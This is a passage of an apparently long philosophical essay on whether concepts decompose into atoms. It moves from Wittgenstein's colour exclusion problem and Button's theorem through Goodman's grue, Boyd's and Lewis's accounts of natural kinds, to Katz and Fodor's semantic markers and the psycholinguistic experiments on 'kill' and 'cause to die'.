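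Frank Ramsey, who reviewed the book in 1923, objected that this raises the same difficulty about particles. The fact that one particle can't be in two places concerns space, time and matter, and it doesn't look like a truth of logic any more than the fact about colours did. Lugg (2025), in *Wittgenstein on Colour, 1916–1950*, thinks Ramsey misread the passage. On his reading, Wittgenstein mentions particles only as a parallel case, not to analyse colours, and the explanation lies in how we represent colour. Just as every person has one height, every point has one colour, so we can write "A is red" as *c*(A) = red, where *c* is a function that assigns a single colour to each point. A function can't have two values for the same argument, so "A is red and A is green" is a contradiction.

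Lugg's reading makes the passage more sensible, and he notes that Ramsey seems never to have repeated the objection after visiting Wittgenstein. But it doesn't identify any atoms. *c*(A) = red and *c*(A) = green exclude each other just as the original propositions did, so they aren't elementary either.

### The repair of 1929

When Wittgenstein returned to philosophy in 1929, he considered how to analyse statements about degrees, such as how bright something is. A natural suggestion is that a degree is a sum of units, so that a lamp with two units of brightness has one unit and another unit. "Exactly one unit" and "exactly two units" would then contradict each other by logic alone, because the second requires a further unit that the first rules out.

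In "Some Remarks on Logical Form", Wittgenstein considered two ways of writing that a lamp has two units of brightness, and neither works. If the units are the same, "the lamp has *b* and the lamp has *b*" means only "the lamp has *b*". If they are different, *b*′ and *b*″, then we could ask whether a lamp with only one unit has *b*′ or *b*″, which is absurd. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this would treat a degree of brightness as a kind of particle attached to the lamp.

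Wittgenstein concluded that no one can analyse statements of degree any further. Elementary propositions must therefore contain numbers, and some of them exclude others. "This point is red" can now be elementary. But the truth table for "this point is red" and "this point is blue" has only three lines, because a rule of syntax removes the line on which both are true. Wittgenstein thought no one could state these rules until the analysis was finished. He soon disowned the paper, and at the meeting for which he had written it, he spoke about infinity in mathematics instead.

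By December Wittgenstein was telling friends in Vienna that we compare a whole system of propositions with reality at once, rather than one proposition at a time, as we lay a ruler with all its marks against an object. If we find that a point is blue, we also know that it isn't red, green or yellow. This describes colours well, but it means giving up the idea that each elementary proposition is true or false independently of the others.

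Historians often say that the problem of colour exclusion led Wittgenstein to abandon the *Tractatus*. Lugg disagrees, noting that Wittgenstein knew Newtonian mechanics well and could hardly have overlooked quantities that come in degrees. He thinks that Wittgenstein's work on mathematics and the geometry of the visual field changed his mind first, and that his view of colour followed. Lugg may be right about the history, but on either account Wittgenstein never produced a set of independent elementary propositions.

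### Counting possibilities

Tim Button (2016), in *Exclusion problems and the cardinality of logical space*, proves that the atomist picture can describe a range of possibilities if and only if their number is a power of two. One half of the proof follows from truth tables, since *n* independent propositions have 2ⁿ combinations of truth values and each combination is one possibility. For the other half, if there are 2ⁿ possibilities, we can pair each one with a different setting of *n* on/off switches, in any way we like. The elementary propositions are then "switch 1 is on", "switch 2 is on", and so on.

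A world that consists of a single point, which must be red, green or blue, has three possible states. The atomist picture fails for this world because it takes elementary propositions to be independent, so the number of possibilities they distinguish must be a power of two. One proposition distinguishes only two possibilities, and two propositions give four combinations, one of which would describe nothing.

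If we add yellow, there are four possibilities and the picture works. But "the point is red" still can't be elementary. In a full truth table each elementary proposition is true on exactly half the lines, so here it must be true of exactly two colours. We could choose these:

| Colour | "Red or green" | "Red or blue" |
|---|---|---|
| Red | true | true |
| Green | true | false |
| Blue | false | true |
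| Yellow | false | false |

The two propositions at the top are independent, and together they determine the colour. But now "red or green" is atomic and "red" is a compound, the conjunction of "red or green" with "red or blue". Anyone looking for simple concepts would have expected the reverse.

The three-colour world fits the picture only if it has infinitely many points. With finitely many, the number of possibilities is a power of three, such as 9 for two points or 27 for three, and no power of three above 1 is a power of two. With infinitely many, three choices at each point yield exactly as many combinations as two choices at each.

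In 2012, Sarah Moss proposed a solution to the colour problem that relies on infinity in a similar way. She says there are as many colours as there are endless sequences of 0s and 1s, so we can pair each colour with its own sequence. The first elementary proposition is that the sequence for this object's colour has a 1 in first place, the second is that it has a 1 in second place, and so on. These propositions are independent, because every sequence belongs to some colour, and together they settle the object's colour. The table above is a miniature version, with 11 for red, 10 for green, 01 for blue and 00 for yellow. If the number of cases isn't a power of two, Moss divides some of them until it is. In the three-colour world, for example, we could count light blue and dark blue separately.

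Button objects that this dividing has to stop at complete possible worlds, because there are no finer distinctions left to draw. Moss therefore has to assume that the number of possible worlds is a power of two. She calls this a weak assumption, but by Button's theorem it is equivalent to the claim that atomism can work. It is hard to see why someone who wasn't already an atomist would believe it.

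The pairing of colours with sequences is also arbitrary. If we change every 0 to 1 and every 1 to 0, we get a second list of propositions that works equally well. But each proposition on the second list is true exactly when its counterpart on the first is false, so the two lists can't both be elementary. Nothing about colour gives us a reason to choose one list over the other, and we can't specify either one in English. In reply to a related worry, Moss says that simplicity is relative to a language. That seems reasonable, but it gives up much of what Wittgenstein wanted from simple objects, which were supposed to be common to every possible world.

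Button uses a toy world to show how strange the atoms can be. Every point of space and time in this world has a temperature, and the temperatures vary smoothly. The number of possibilities is an infinite power of two, so the world has an atomic description in terms of switches. But flicking one switch might make everything hot turn cold, and flicking another might freeze a scattering of unconnected points. The same world also has endless other atomic descriptions. Button concludes that there is no guarantee that an exclusion problem has a solution, and that if it has any, it has too many.

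### Three ways to sort four titles

The same surplus of solutions appears with king, queen, prince and princess. There are four titles, so two independent properties can sort them, provided that each applies to exactly two of the four. MALE and MONARCH are the obvious choice. But there is a third way to divide four things into two pairs. Let us call anyone who is either a king or a princess a "kess":

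| Title | Male | Monarch | Kess |
|---|---|---|---|
| King | yes | yes | yes |
| Queen | no | yes | no |
| Prince | yes | no | no |
| Princess | no | no | yes |

Any two of these columns are enough to tell the four titles apart. A king is a male monarch if the atoms are MALE and MONARCH, a male kess if they are MALE and KESS, and a monarch who is a kess if they are MONARCH and KESS.

Having to define KESS with "or" does not show that it is complex, because the need for "or" depends on which properties we start with. If we start with MALE and KESS, we have to define monarchs as the people who are both male and kesses or neither. Similarly, if we start with MONARCH and KESS, males are the people who are both monarchs and kesses or neither. Each of the three properties stands in the same relation to the other two, so we have no logical reason to favour any pair.

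We have other reasons to favour MALE. It applies to stags and bulls as well as princes, and biologists can predict a good deal from it. If we learn that someone is a kess, we can predict almost nothing about them that we couldn't have worked out from the two titles. These are good reasons to think MALE is closer to a natural kind than KESS, but they concern the world, and KESS would still serve as an atom. MONARCH depends on human laws and is hardly a natural kind either.

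The number of possible sets of independent atoms grows quickly with the number of cases. If we count a property and its negation as one, there are three sets for four cases, 840 for eight, and more than 54 billion for sixteen. So even when independent atoms exist, independence is a very weak guide to which ones to choose. Mathematical theories of features in language models will need other kinds of conditions to single out one set.

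### The chessboard and the broom

The *Tractatus* had treated "everything is so-and-so" as a long "and" statement with one clause for each object. In lectures in 1932, Wittgenstein said this was wrong because it fails when there are infinitely many objects. He thought he had also made a deeper mistake, "confusing logical analysis with chemical analysis". A chemist can discover what a substance consists of. Wittgenstein had assumed that propositions likewise have a final analysis to be discovered, although he had never fully explained how to find it or exactly what an analysis was supposed to preserve.

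Wittgenstein discusses simples in sections 46 to 64 of his *Philosophical Investigations*, published in 1953, two years after his death. He quotes the theory of elements from the *Theaetetus* and says that Russell's "individuals" and his own "objects" were elements of this kind. Then he asks what the simple parts of a chair are. They might be the pieces of wood, the molecules or the atoms. He points out that "simple" means "not composite", and that a thing can be composite in many senses.

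A chessboard seems obviously composite, since it consists of thirty-two white and thirty-two black squares, but we could also say that it consists of the colours black and white and a pattern of squares. Both answers are correct, and neither is more correct until someone explains what they want to know. Wittgenstein compares a person who asks whether a thing is composite, without giving the word a use, to a schoolboy who had to sort verbs into active and passive and racked his brains over whether sleeping is something active.

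Wittgenstein then invents a language for which the theory in the *Theaetetus* is true. Its speakers describe figures made of nine coloured squares by listing the colours in order, with R for red, G for green, W for white and B for black. In this language the coloured squares are simple. A figure described as RRBGGGRWW has nine squares and four colours, so we could say that it consists of nine elements or of four. He thinks it doesn't matter which we say as long as we avoid misunderstandings.

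He also explains in a new way why it seems that simple things must exist. Suppose the speakers keep a sample of each colour and use it to decide what counts as R or G. They couldn't use the words this way without the samples. So the samples must exist, but only because the speakers have given them a role in the language, as a community may use a particular bar to fix the length of a metre. If this is right, anyone who accepts step 5 of the argument for simple objects mistakes a requirement of one way of speaking for a fact about every possible world.

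In section 60, Wittgenstein considers someone who says that his broom is in the corner. The speaker probably hasn't thought about the stick or the brush separately. If he ordered someone to bring the broomstick and the brush fitted to it, the other person might well ask why he put it so oddly, and whether he just wanted the broom. The order achieves the same thing as "Bring me the broom." We may be inclined to call the longer order more fundamental because it mentions the parts, and to think that people who know only the shorter one are missing something. Wittgenstein replies that people who know only the longer one may be missing something too.

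Wittgenstein returns to the coloured squares to illustrate this. He imagines people who have no words for single colours but have names for certain pairs, such as U for a rectangle that is half red and half green. They may see the combination as one thing with a character of its own, as we might see the French tricolour, even though we would want to analyse U into red and green. He asks in what sense their signs need analysis, and suggests that a language with words for the single colours would simply be a different one.

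## Natural kinds and the choice of basic terms, from 1955

We have no logical reason to prefer MALE and MONARCH to KESS as atoms. The American philosopher Nelson Goodman described a similar tie between sets of terms in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), but there the choice of terms also affects what we should expect to happen.

### Green and grue

Every emerald examined so far has been green, so we expect the next one to be green too. Goodman invented a word, "grue", that raises a problem for this inference. A thing is grue if it is green and somebody examines it before a certain future date, say the start of 2030, or if it is blue and nobody examines it before then.

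The emeralds we have examined are all early and green, so they are all grue. If a generalisation gains support from its instances, "all emeralds are grue" now has as much support as "all emeralds are green". But the two disagree about late emeralds. An emerald first dug up in 2031 has to be blue to be grue. It wouldn't have to change colour, because it would have been blue in the ground all along. *Goodman's new riddle of induction*, a set of lecture notes, concludes that instances support some generalisations and not others. Goodman (1984) later wrote that an induction that uses the wrong categories is invalid even if its conclusion happens to be true.

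One might object that GRUE is obviously a compound, since its definition contains an "or" and a date. Goodman's answer uses a second invented word, "bleen", for things that are early and blue, or late and green. We can then define each pair of words from the other:

- Grue: early and green, or late and blue
- Bleen: early and blue, or late and green
- Green: early and grue, or late and bleen
- Blue: early and bleen, or late and grue

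The last two definitions have the same form as the first two. For somebody who grew up with "grue" and "bleen", the definition of "green" would be the one that needs an "or" and a date. We can even define the date using "green" and "grue". Among things that are either green or blue, the early ones are those that are both green and grue, or neither green nor grue. We defined MONARCH from MALE and KESS in the same way.

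Physics gives a reason to prefer "green" to "grue" only to someone who already has an ordinary word for wavelength. Described with that word, green things reflect light of roughly one wavelength whether or not anyone examines them, while early grue things reflect one wavelength and late grue things another. But a speaker of the grue language could replace "wavelength" with a word that switches in 2030, and do the same for every other term in optics. We could not tell from the definitions alone that he had chosen badly.

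Goodman's solution was that "green" is better entrenched than "grue", because people have used "green" in many predictions and "grue" in none. Critics find this too accidental a basis for induction, since a different history would have favoured different words. Goodman didn't expect to find one true set of basic terms. In his dissertation, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman*, he says that the basic elements of a system "simply constitute one possible starting point". On this view, a concept is a leaf only relative to a system that somebody has chosen to build.

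### Similarity before and after science

In *Natural Kinds*, W. V. Quine (1969) gave a more psychological answer. Green emeralds are alike in a way that grue ones aren't, and we are born with a sense of such likeness. In Quine's example, an animal rewarded for responding to a red circle will respond to a pink ellipse more readily than to a blue triangle. Without some such ranking, it could never learn a habit, because every new stimulus would be as much like the circle as any other. Quine used natural selection to explain why our inborn groupings work as well as they do. Animals whose groupings led to bad predictions were less likely to survive and reproduce.

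Those groupings are only where we start. Quine describes how our sense of similarity develops from an animal one towards one "determined by scientific hypotheses". For example, anatomists class whales with cows, although whales look like fish. Colour matters a great deal to our inborn sense of similarity but little to physics, and Quine thought colours would not count as kinds from a cosmic point of view. He also thought that a mature science no longer needs an unexplained notion of similarity. A chemist, for instance, can compare two molecules by their atoms and how they are arranged.

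Quine's account gives two sets of basic concepts. For a learner, they are concepts of qualities that seem alike or different before any teaching, such as red. For a science, they are the terms its current theory leaves undefined. RED is basic for the learner but not for the physicist. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science makes the related point that innate categories, and those children acquire early, may not have the same status as the categories of a developed science.

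Quine also used kinds to solve Carl Hempel's puzzle about ravens. A black raven supports the claim that all ravens are black. That claim is equivalent to "all non-black things are non-ravens", so a white shoe seems to support it too. Quine replied that a white shoe supports neither claim, because non-black things and non-ravens are not kinds. This matters for decomposition because negation is a good operation for building concepts, but it can turn a concept that picks out a kind, as RAVEN may, into one that does not, such as NOT A RAVEN.

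### The structure of water

Saul Kripke, in lectures of 1970, and Hilary Putnam, in *The Meaning of 'Meaning'* (1975), identified natural kinds by their hidden structure. Putnam imagined a planet, Twin Earth, whose lakes contain a liquid that looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical formula, abbreviated XYZ. Nobody could have told the two liquids apart in 1750, but Putnam held that even then the English word "water" applied only to H₂O. On his account, English speakers used the word for whatever was the same stuff as the samples around them, and structure determines whether something is the same stuff, even if nobody knows that structure.

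People in 1750 had the concept WATER, but Henry Cavendish did not identify hydrogen as a distinct substance until 1766, so HYDROGEN can't have been part of their concept. CLEAR DRINKABLE LIQUID can't have been its definition either, because XYZ is also a clear drinkable liquid but isn't water. WATER may have had no parts, as Jerry Fodor would later argue about most concepts that single words express, or it may have had unexpected ones, such as SAME STUFF AS and something that pointed to a sample.

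The concept WATER, like GOLD, may not be built from simpler concepts, even though the substance itself has structure. Something basic in the world would have no hidden structure to find.

An older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on natural kinds mentions a debate among philosophers of chemistry over whether microstructure alone distinguishes chemical kinds. Liquid water contains charged fragments as well as H₂O molecules, because some of the molecules are always exchanging hydrogen nuclei. Much of its behaviour comes from the weak bonds between molecules. "H₂O" is also the formula for ice and steam. It gives the ingredients of water correctly, but water, like Aristotle's syllable, is more than its ingredients.

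### Dogs without an essence

Hidden structure works less well for defining kinds of living things, because biologists don't expect to find a gene that all dogs and no other animals have. Richard Boyd (1991), in *Realism, Anti-Foundationalism and the Enthusiasm for Natural Kinds*, defines biological kinds by clusters of properties that tend to occur together because of some mechanism. In sexually reproducing species, interbreeding is an important part of that mechanism. A dog that has lost a leg and never barks is still a dog, since no single property in the cluster is necessary.

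Boyd accepts that some animals will therefore be neither clearly in a species nor clearly outside it. New species arise through intermediate populations, so drawing a sharp line would hide what evolutionary theory has to explain. He also thinks that biologists have to discover which properties and mechanisms count, and that they can't do this by reflecting on what they mean by "dog".

A species is near the bottom of the tree of kinds, so DOG is close to being a taxonomic leaf. It has no compositional leaves of the classical sort, because no list of conditions is both necessary and sufficient for being a dog. We could still analyse each property in the cluster, but Boyd's account doesn't require that analysis to end in simple concepts.

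Clusters probably don't cover every natural kind. Nobody knows of a mechanism that holds an electron's charge and mass together, yet electrons are as clear an example of a natural kind as any. In *NK≠HPC*, Magnus (2014) argues that being such a cluster is neither necessary nor sufficient for being a natural kind. He proposes that some natural kinds consist of clusters, but that clusters don't define what a natural kind is.

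### Perfectly natural properties

In *New Work for a Theory of Universals*, David Lewis (1983) counts any class of actual or possible things, however miscellaneous, as a property. Any two things then share infinitely many properties and differ in infinitely many others, so shared properties alone can't explain why two emeralds are alike. Lewis therefore singles out a small minority of perfectly natural properties. Things resemble each other because they share these, and their causal powers depend on them. Mass and charge are likely examples, and he leaves it to physics to find the rest.

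Perfectly natural properties are the basic elements of Lewis's system. He compares a complete inventory of them to a primitive vocabulary for describing the world. He models them on the universals of the Australian philosopher D. M. Armstrong, who accepts GOLDEN AND ROUND as a universal but rejects NOT GOLDEN and GOLDEN OR WOODEN. Armstrong allows "and", though it adds nothing new, because the world might be infinitely complex, and then there might be no smallest list from which we could describe everything. The world's properties could keep dividing without end, even though our concepts can't because our minds are finite.

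Most properties that people talk about are less than perfectly natural. In *Putnam's Paradox* (1984), Lewis ranks classes by naturalness, placing silver things above metal things, metal things above green things, green things above grue things, and all of these far above a random assortment. He says that chains of definability connect the less natural classes to the most natural ones, and that these chains are long for cats and puddles and longer still for completely miscellaneous classes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Properties*, he stated in 1986 that one property is more natural than another if it has a shorter and less complex definition in terms of perfectly natural properties.

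Starting from the vocabulary of physics breaks the tie between "green" and "grue", because "grue" then needs a longer definition. The definition of "green" is already long, and the definition of "grue" has to include it, along with a definition of "blue" and the date.

Lewis treats Kripke's puzzle about "quaddition" the same way. Quaddition gives the same results as addition for small numbers but always gives 5 when either number is large enough. Nothing a person has done with small numbers shows that they were adding and not quadding. Lewis says they were adding, other things being equal, because quadding is "worse by a disjunction".

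But we can't use length to find out which properties are perfectly natural. Lewis shows that any theory S, however complicated, can be reduced to one short axiom if we can choose any basic terms we like. Let F be a predicate that applies to everything in a world where S is true and to nothing in any other world. Then the axiom "everything is F" expresses the whole theory. Lewis rules out F by requiring that the basic terms stand for perfectly natural properties, so we have to know which properties these are before we can compare lengths. Leibniz had the same difficulty in assigning his prime numbers.

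Philosophers disagree about whether to accept the distinction. Dorr and Hawthorne report in *Naturalness* that some have enthusiastically taken up Lewis's vocabulary, while others consider it a serious turn for the worse in metaphysics. *No Work For a Theory of Universals* tries to rebuild several of Lewis's theories, including his accounts of counterfactuals and reference, without perfectly natural properties.

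### Atoms that aren't kinds, and kinds that aren't atoms

Suppose Ann and Ben use the same classes but learned them differently. Ann learned GREEN and BLUE from samples and built GRUE out of them, while Ben learned GRUE and BLEEN first and built GREEN out of those. GRUE therefore has parts for Ann but not for Ben. This difference doesn't affect whether the class of green things or the class of grue things is more useful for predicting what emeralds will look like in 2031. So whether a concept has parts can vary between thinkers while the class stays equally useful for prediction.

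All four combinations seem to occur:

| | Natural kind | Not a natural kind |
|---|---|---|
| **Plausibly no parts** | WATER | GREEN |
| **Has parts** | EKA-SILICON | NOT A RAVEN |

Germanium is as clear a natural kind as any, and Dmitri Mendeleev first picked it out with a compound concept. In 1871 he described an undiscovered element, "eka-silicon", as the one that belonged one place below silicon in his table, so his concept had SILICON and BELOW among its parts. He predicted an atomic weight of 72 and a density of 5.5. Clemens Winkler isolated the element in 1886 and named it germanium. The modern values are about 72.6 and 5.3.

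A short definition doesn't guarantee a useful kind either, even if its terms are perfectly natural. The class of things that are negatively charged or have a mass of exactly one gram has a much shorter definition than any a physicist could write for CAT. It includes every electron and any raisin with a mass of exactly one gram. Learning that something belongs to this class lets us predict almost nothing else about it, whereas learning that an animal is a cat lets us predict what it eats, how its heart works and roughly how long it will live. Yet by the 1986 rule this class is far more natural than the class of cats, which suggests that length is a poor measure of what makes a kind useful.

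Lewis had another idea in 1983 that works better for cats. A property such as being metallic may be fairly natural because it corresponds to a close-knit family of universals, and every metallic thing has at least one of them. The property's naturalness depends on how the members of the family are related, not on how many words it takes to list them.

Lewis does connect kinds with concepts in one respect. He holds that if everything a person has ever thought or said fits both GREEN and GRUE, she means green, because green is more natural. She would have to do something extra to mean grue. This may well be right, but it concerns what her concept is about, not whether the concept has parts. Lewis also points out that people had words for cats and stones long before they had words for the properties of quarks, so the world's most basic properties can be among the last that people form concepts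 of.

### Is there such a kind as king?

Whether someone is a king depends on what people do. When the French National Convention abolished the monarchy in September 1792, Louis XVI stopped being a king, although nothing in his body had changed. A vote could not have changed whether his gold was gold. KING is therefore not a natural kind by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's standard, which excludes kinds that depend on human actions.

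Boyd uses a more generous standard. He argues that the more we rely on a category to predict and explain things, the more closely its definition has to fit the causes at work. The definition of "gene" should therefore contain very little convention, while the definition of "fish fork" can be almost entirely conventional. Being legally married in New York is a mixture. The law refers to consent, which is a real psychological matter, but also to properly ordained clergy, and what counts as proper ordination is largely arbitrary.

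KING is a mixture of the same sort. Whether a man becomes king by an oath, an anointing or a proclamation depends on local convention. But if we learn that someone is a king, we can guess that he is related to the previous ruler and that the birth of a son will matter to his ministers. Historians can explain wars by the death of a king without an heir, as with Charles II of Spain in 1700. Laws of succession, courts, armies and each subject's belief that the others will obey keep this cluster of properties together. Even the elected kings of Poland fit this account, because the cluster can persist without one of its properties.

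KESS does much worse, because no law or custom produces anything that kings and princesses share but queens and princes lack. So Boyd's account gives us a reason to prefer MONARCH to KESS.

The philosopher Ian Hacking objected that people, unlike gold, react to how others classify them. A prince who becomes king starts behaving like one, and his behaviour may change what people expect of kings. Boyd accepts this but says that classifications affect the world only through ordinary causes, so what we call Charlemagne today can't change anything he did. In *On Boyd* (1991), Hacking welcomed the theory of clusters but still refused to count human kinds as natural kinds.

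This seems to be partly a dispute about the phrase "natural kind". Both sides can agree that we can predict some things from the fact that a man is a king, and that we could no longer do so if people stopped treating anyone as a king. But agreeing on this gives us no reason to think that KING has MALE and MONARCH as parts, or that it doesn't.

### Kinds for a purpose

Goodman preferred to speak of "relevant" kinds. Hacking (2007), in *Natural Kinds: Rosy Dawn, Scholastic Twilight*, explains that on Goodman's view the only general thing we can say about kinds is that some are relevant to this or that purpose. For example, a lungfish swims and has gills, so someone interested in how animals live in water will class it with salmon. Someone interested in ancestry will class it with cows, because lungfish share a more recent common ancestor with cows than with salmon. It would be odd to insist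 that only one of these classifications is right.

A realist can agree that our interests determine which question we ask and still hold that the world determines the answer. For example, people who study ancestry didn't want lungfish to be closer to cows, and many were surprised to find that they were. Hacking himself allows that a class may be relevant to somebody because of facts about farms, stars or the nucleus of an atom, and he thinks Goodman may have overstated his case. Ereshefsky and Reydon argue that a theory of natural kinds should fit the varied aims scientists actually have when they classify things, and they too try to say what makes such kinds natural.

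Lewis denies that we make a property natural by taking an interest in it. The example of grue makes this plausible. A jeweller who expected emeralds to be blue in 2031, and bought blue velvet to match, would probably lose money, however much he cared about grueness. But the realist's reply also allows several good classifications of the same animals, so it doesn't give us a single set of basic concepts. Lewis does expect there to be a single set of basic properties, but he expects physicists to find it, and it will not include FISH or KING.

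## Word meanings taken apart, and Fodor's reply, 1963 to 1998

English speakers can understand sentences they have never heard before. They also notice that "silent paint" is odd and that "oculist" and "eye doctor" mean the same thing. Jerrold Katz and Jerry Fodor, in *The Structure of a Semantic Theory* (1963), tried to explain these abilities by splitting word meanings into "atomic concepts". Katz defended the idea throughout his career, but Fodor became its best-known opponent. By 1998 he held that almost every concept a single word expresses is itself atomic.

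### Four kinds of bachelor

Dictionaries give the noun "bachelor" four senses. Katz and Fodor divided the content of each sense into markers, which recur throughout the vocabulary, and a distinguisher, which covers whatever is peculiar to that sense. They wrote markers in round brackets and distinguishers in square ones. Slightly shortened, their entry comes to this:

| Sense | Markers | Distinguisher |
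|---|---|---|
| Unmarried man | (Human) (Male) | [who has never married] |
| Knight | (Human) (Male) | [young, serving under another knight's standard] |
| Graduate | (Human) | [who has the lowest academic degree] |
| Seal | (Animal) (Male) | [young fur seal with no mate in the breeding season] |

In this notation "king" is (Human) (Male) [who reigns over a nation], and "queen" is the same with (Female) in place of (Male). Katz and Fodor call two words sex-antonyms if their entries differ only in this way, as "uncle" and "aunt" or "bull" and "cow" do. Deleting the contrast between (Male) and (Female) would make all these pairs synonyms, while deleting the distinguisher about seals would affect hardly anything except one sense of "bachelor".

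Markers also explain how a sentence narrows the senses of its words. "Light" has one sense under (Color) and another under (Weight), and in "the stuff is light enough to carry" the last three words exclude the first. When the rest of a sentence excludes every sense of a word, the sentence is anomalous, as with "silent paint". Only markers can do this, because Katz and Fodor wanted them to represent everything systematic about meaning.

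The distinguishers are not atoms, since [Who has never married] contains NEVER and MARRIED. Katz and Fodor offer no general account of what goes inside the square brackets. The distinguishers could be analysed further, but Katz and Fodor stop there because more analysis would be of no use to the rest of the theory.

Markers and distinguishers are also hard to keep apart. Bolinger (1965) criticised the idea of a marker in *The atomization of meaning*. Nobody can become a man who has never married, so, strictly speaking, "he became a bachelor last June" must be about a degree or a knighthood. If only markers can exclude a sense, then the distinguisher [who has never married] has to supply a marker.

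Katz and Fodor had noticed that practically any fact can help us choose between two readings of a sentence. For example, we know that a shop selling alligator shoes doesn't sell shoes for alligators, because alligators don't wear shoes. Katz and Fodor made a party game of this, in which one player supplied an obscure fact and the others invented a sentence that it would disambiguate. They concluded that a theory of meaning should leave out knowledge of the world. But anyone can play the same game with the contents of the square brackets, and each round would add another marker to the list.

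According to Begley, Katz often explained his theory by comparing it to physical atomism and chemistry. Wittgenstein had come to see his own similar comparison as a mistake.

### What the parts were supposed to explain

If KING consists of HUMAN, MALE and MONARCH, those three parts can explain several things at once:

- Learning: a child acquires KING by putting the parts together.
- Categorisation: we decide whether somebody is a king by checking whether he is human, male and a monarch.
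- Inference: we can conclude that a king is male without looking at any kings, because MALE is already in the concept.
- Reference: KING applies to whatever satisfies all three conditions.

Laurence and Margolis give examples of the first and third. In 1973 the psychologist Eve Clark described how children might build up the meaning of "brother". They start with MALE and NOT ADULT, so that a brother is much the same as a boy. Later they drop the restriction on age, add SIBLING, and finally learn that the relation is reciprocal. Katz split CHAIR into ten markers, including PORTABLE and SOMETHING WITH LEGS. On this analysis, "there is a chair in the room" entails that there is something portable in the room.

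The inference fails if the chair is a stone throne. Still, a single hypothesis accounts for learning, categorisation, inference and reference, so its supporters could reasonably hope to improve the definitions later.

### Painting the Sistine Chapel

The definitions did not improve much. Putnam (1970), in *Is Semantics Possible?*, accepted that "bachelor" has an explicit definition but said that the overwhelming majority of general names don't. Even that definition is disputed, because many people hesitate to call the Pope a bachelor.

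In 1981 Fodor tried to define the verb "paint" while allowing himself to use the noun. Laurence and Margolis go through his attempts:

1. To paint something is to cover it with paint. But if a paint factory explodes and covers the bystanders, it hasn't painted them.
2. An agent has to do the covering. But somebody who kicks over a bucket and covers her new shoes hasn't painted her shoes.
3. The agent has to do it intentionally. But Michelangelo intentionally covered the ceiling of the Sistine Chapel with paint, and what he painted was a picture on the ceiling.
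4. Covering the thing has to be the agent's primary intention. But when Michelangelo dipped his brush, he primarily intended to cover its tip, and he wasn't painting his brush.

Fodor gave up at this point. Laurence and Margolis suggest that some of these descriptions may sound odd without being false. Perhaps Michelangelo did paint the ceiling, but we avoid saying so because it makes him sound like a decorator.

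A concept may also have parts that nobody can list, as Leibniz said of RED. But failed definitions still count against the theory, because it requires definitions that pick out the right things, and after more than two thousand years of trying there are very few that everyone accepts.

### Killing and causing to die

In 1970 Fodor argued from grammar that the verb "kill" does not come from the phrase "cause to die", even though the phrase seems to define it and "kill" looks easier to define than "paint". *Fodor & decomposition* (Harley 2004) sets out his arguments, some of which use "melt" as a parallel case.

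The first concerns "did so". In "John caused Mary to die, and it surprised me that she did so", "did so" refers to Mary's dying. If the meaning of "kill" contained "die", we should also be able to say "John killed Mary, and it surprised me that she did so", but we can't.

The second concerns time. Floyd can cause a glass to melt on Sunday by heating it on Saturday, but it is wrong to say that he melted it on Sunday by heating it on Saturday. "Caused the glass to melt" describes two events, each with its own date, while "melted the glass" seems to describe only one.

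The third argument concerns the means of death. In "John caused Bill to die by swallowing his tongue", Bill may have done the swallowing, but in "John killed Bill by swallowing his tongue", John must have done it.

Harley thinks that later theories of syntax can answer the arguments about time and means. "Caused Bill to die" has two clauses, so a date or a means can attach in two places, whereas "killed Bill" has only one clause. A verb could therefore have a cause and a result among its parts and still allow only one date. She also points out that "he emptied the bottle again" is ambiguous, because he may have emptied it twice or somebody else may have emptied it the first time. On the second reading, "again" applies only to the bottle being empty, which suggests that EMPTY is a separate part of the verb.

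Harley concedes that "kill" may have no such part, so Fodor could be right about his own example. She also thinks his deeper worry is about what CAUSE means in these analyses. If it doesn't mean the same as the English word "cause", a linguist who uses it in a definition has to say what it means. She suggests it is closer to "make", as in "make sick", which behaves like "melt" in the sentences about time. That seems a sensible repair, but it shows how much a definition can change while its supporters still call it the same analysis.

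### Experiments on readers and listeners

If CONVINCE means CAUSE TO BELIEVE, and so contains BELIEVE, then "convince" might take more mental work to understand than "believe". In 1974 the psychologist Walter Kintsch tested this by having people listen to sentences and react as soon as they heard a particular speech sound. An earlier experiment had shown that people react more slowly just after a rare word, presumably because rare words take more effort. Kintsch put the sound after "convinced" in one sentence and after "believed" in another, and did the same with other pairs of equally common words. People did not react more slowly after the supposedly more complex words.

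Instead of measuring reaction times, Fodor, Garrett and colleagues (1980), in *Against definitions*, asked participants to rate how closely two words in a sentence were related. Earlier work by Willem Levelt had suggested that such ratings reflect grammatical structure, including structure that isn't visible on the surface. *Against definitions* became the most cited case against decomposition, and Pitt (1999), in *In defense of definitions*, gives a critical account of its method.

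The test compared "John killed Mary" with "John hit Mary". If "killed" means "caused to die", the first sentence has a hidden clause in which Mary is the subject of "die", and John is outside that clause. In the second sentence, John is the subject of "hit" and Mary is its object. So people should rate "John" and "Mary" as less closely related in the first sentence.

To find out whether ratings could detect differences of this sort, the experimenters also used sentences in which the difference didn't come from a definition. "All of the men left" attributes leaving to the men, while "none of the men left" does not. "John ate an apple" relates John to some apple, but he can want an apple without there being any particular apple he wants. The ratings differed between the sentences in these pairs, but not between sentences about killing and sentences about hitting.

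Pitt objects that this check doesn't help, because a method that can detect the difference between "all" and "none" may still be unable to detect the parts of a definition, and nobody had an agreed example of a definition to test it on. Without such an example, we can conclude little from finding no difference between "kill" and "hit".

In *Related intuitions and the mental representation of causative verbs in adults and children*, Gergely and Bever (1986) had already found, using three techniques, that how related two words seem does not depend on how far apart they are in the structure of the sentence. If so, the ratings could not have revealed a hidden clause even if there were one.

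Kintsch's result is harder to explain away, but Laurence and Margolis describe two ways to do it. People may store a familiar definition as a single chunk and use it without unpacking it, as we can recognise a word without spelling it out. Or the connection between CONVINCE and BELIEVE may be an inference that people are ready to draw, which would take time only when they drew it. The experiments don't support decomposition, but they are far from refuting it.

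### Parts and inferences

The argument from inference was that "every king is male" seems to be true because of what "king" means, whereas "every king of France is dead" is true because of history. Philosophers call truths of the first sort analytic. Quine attacked the idea of a principled division between the two sorts in "Two Dogmas of Empiricism" (1951).

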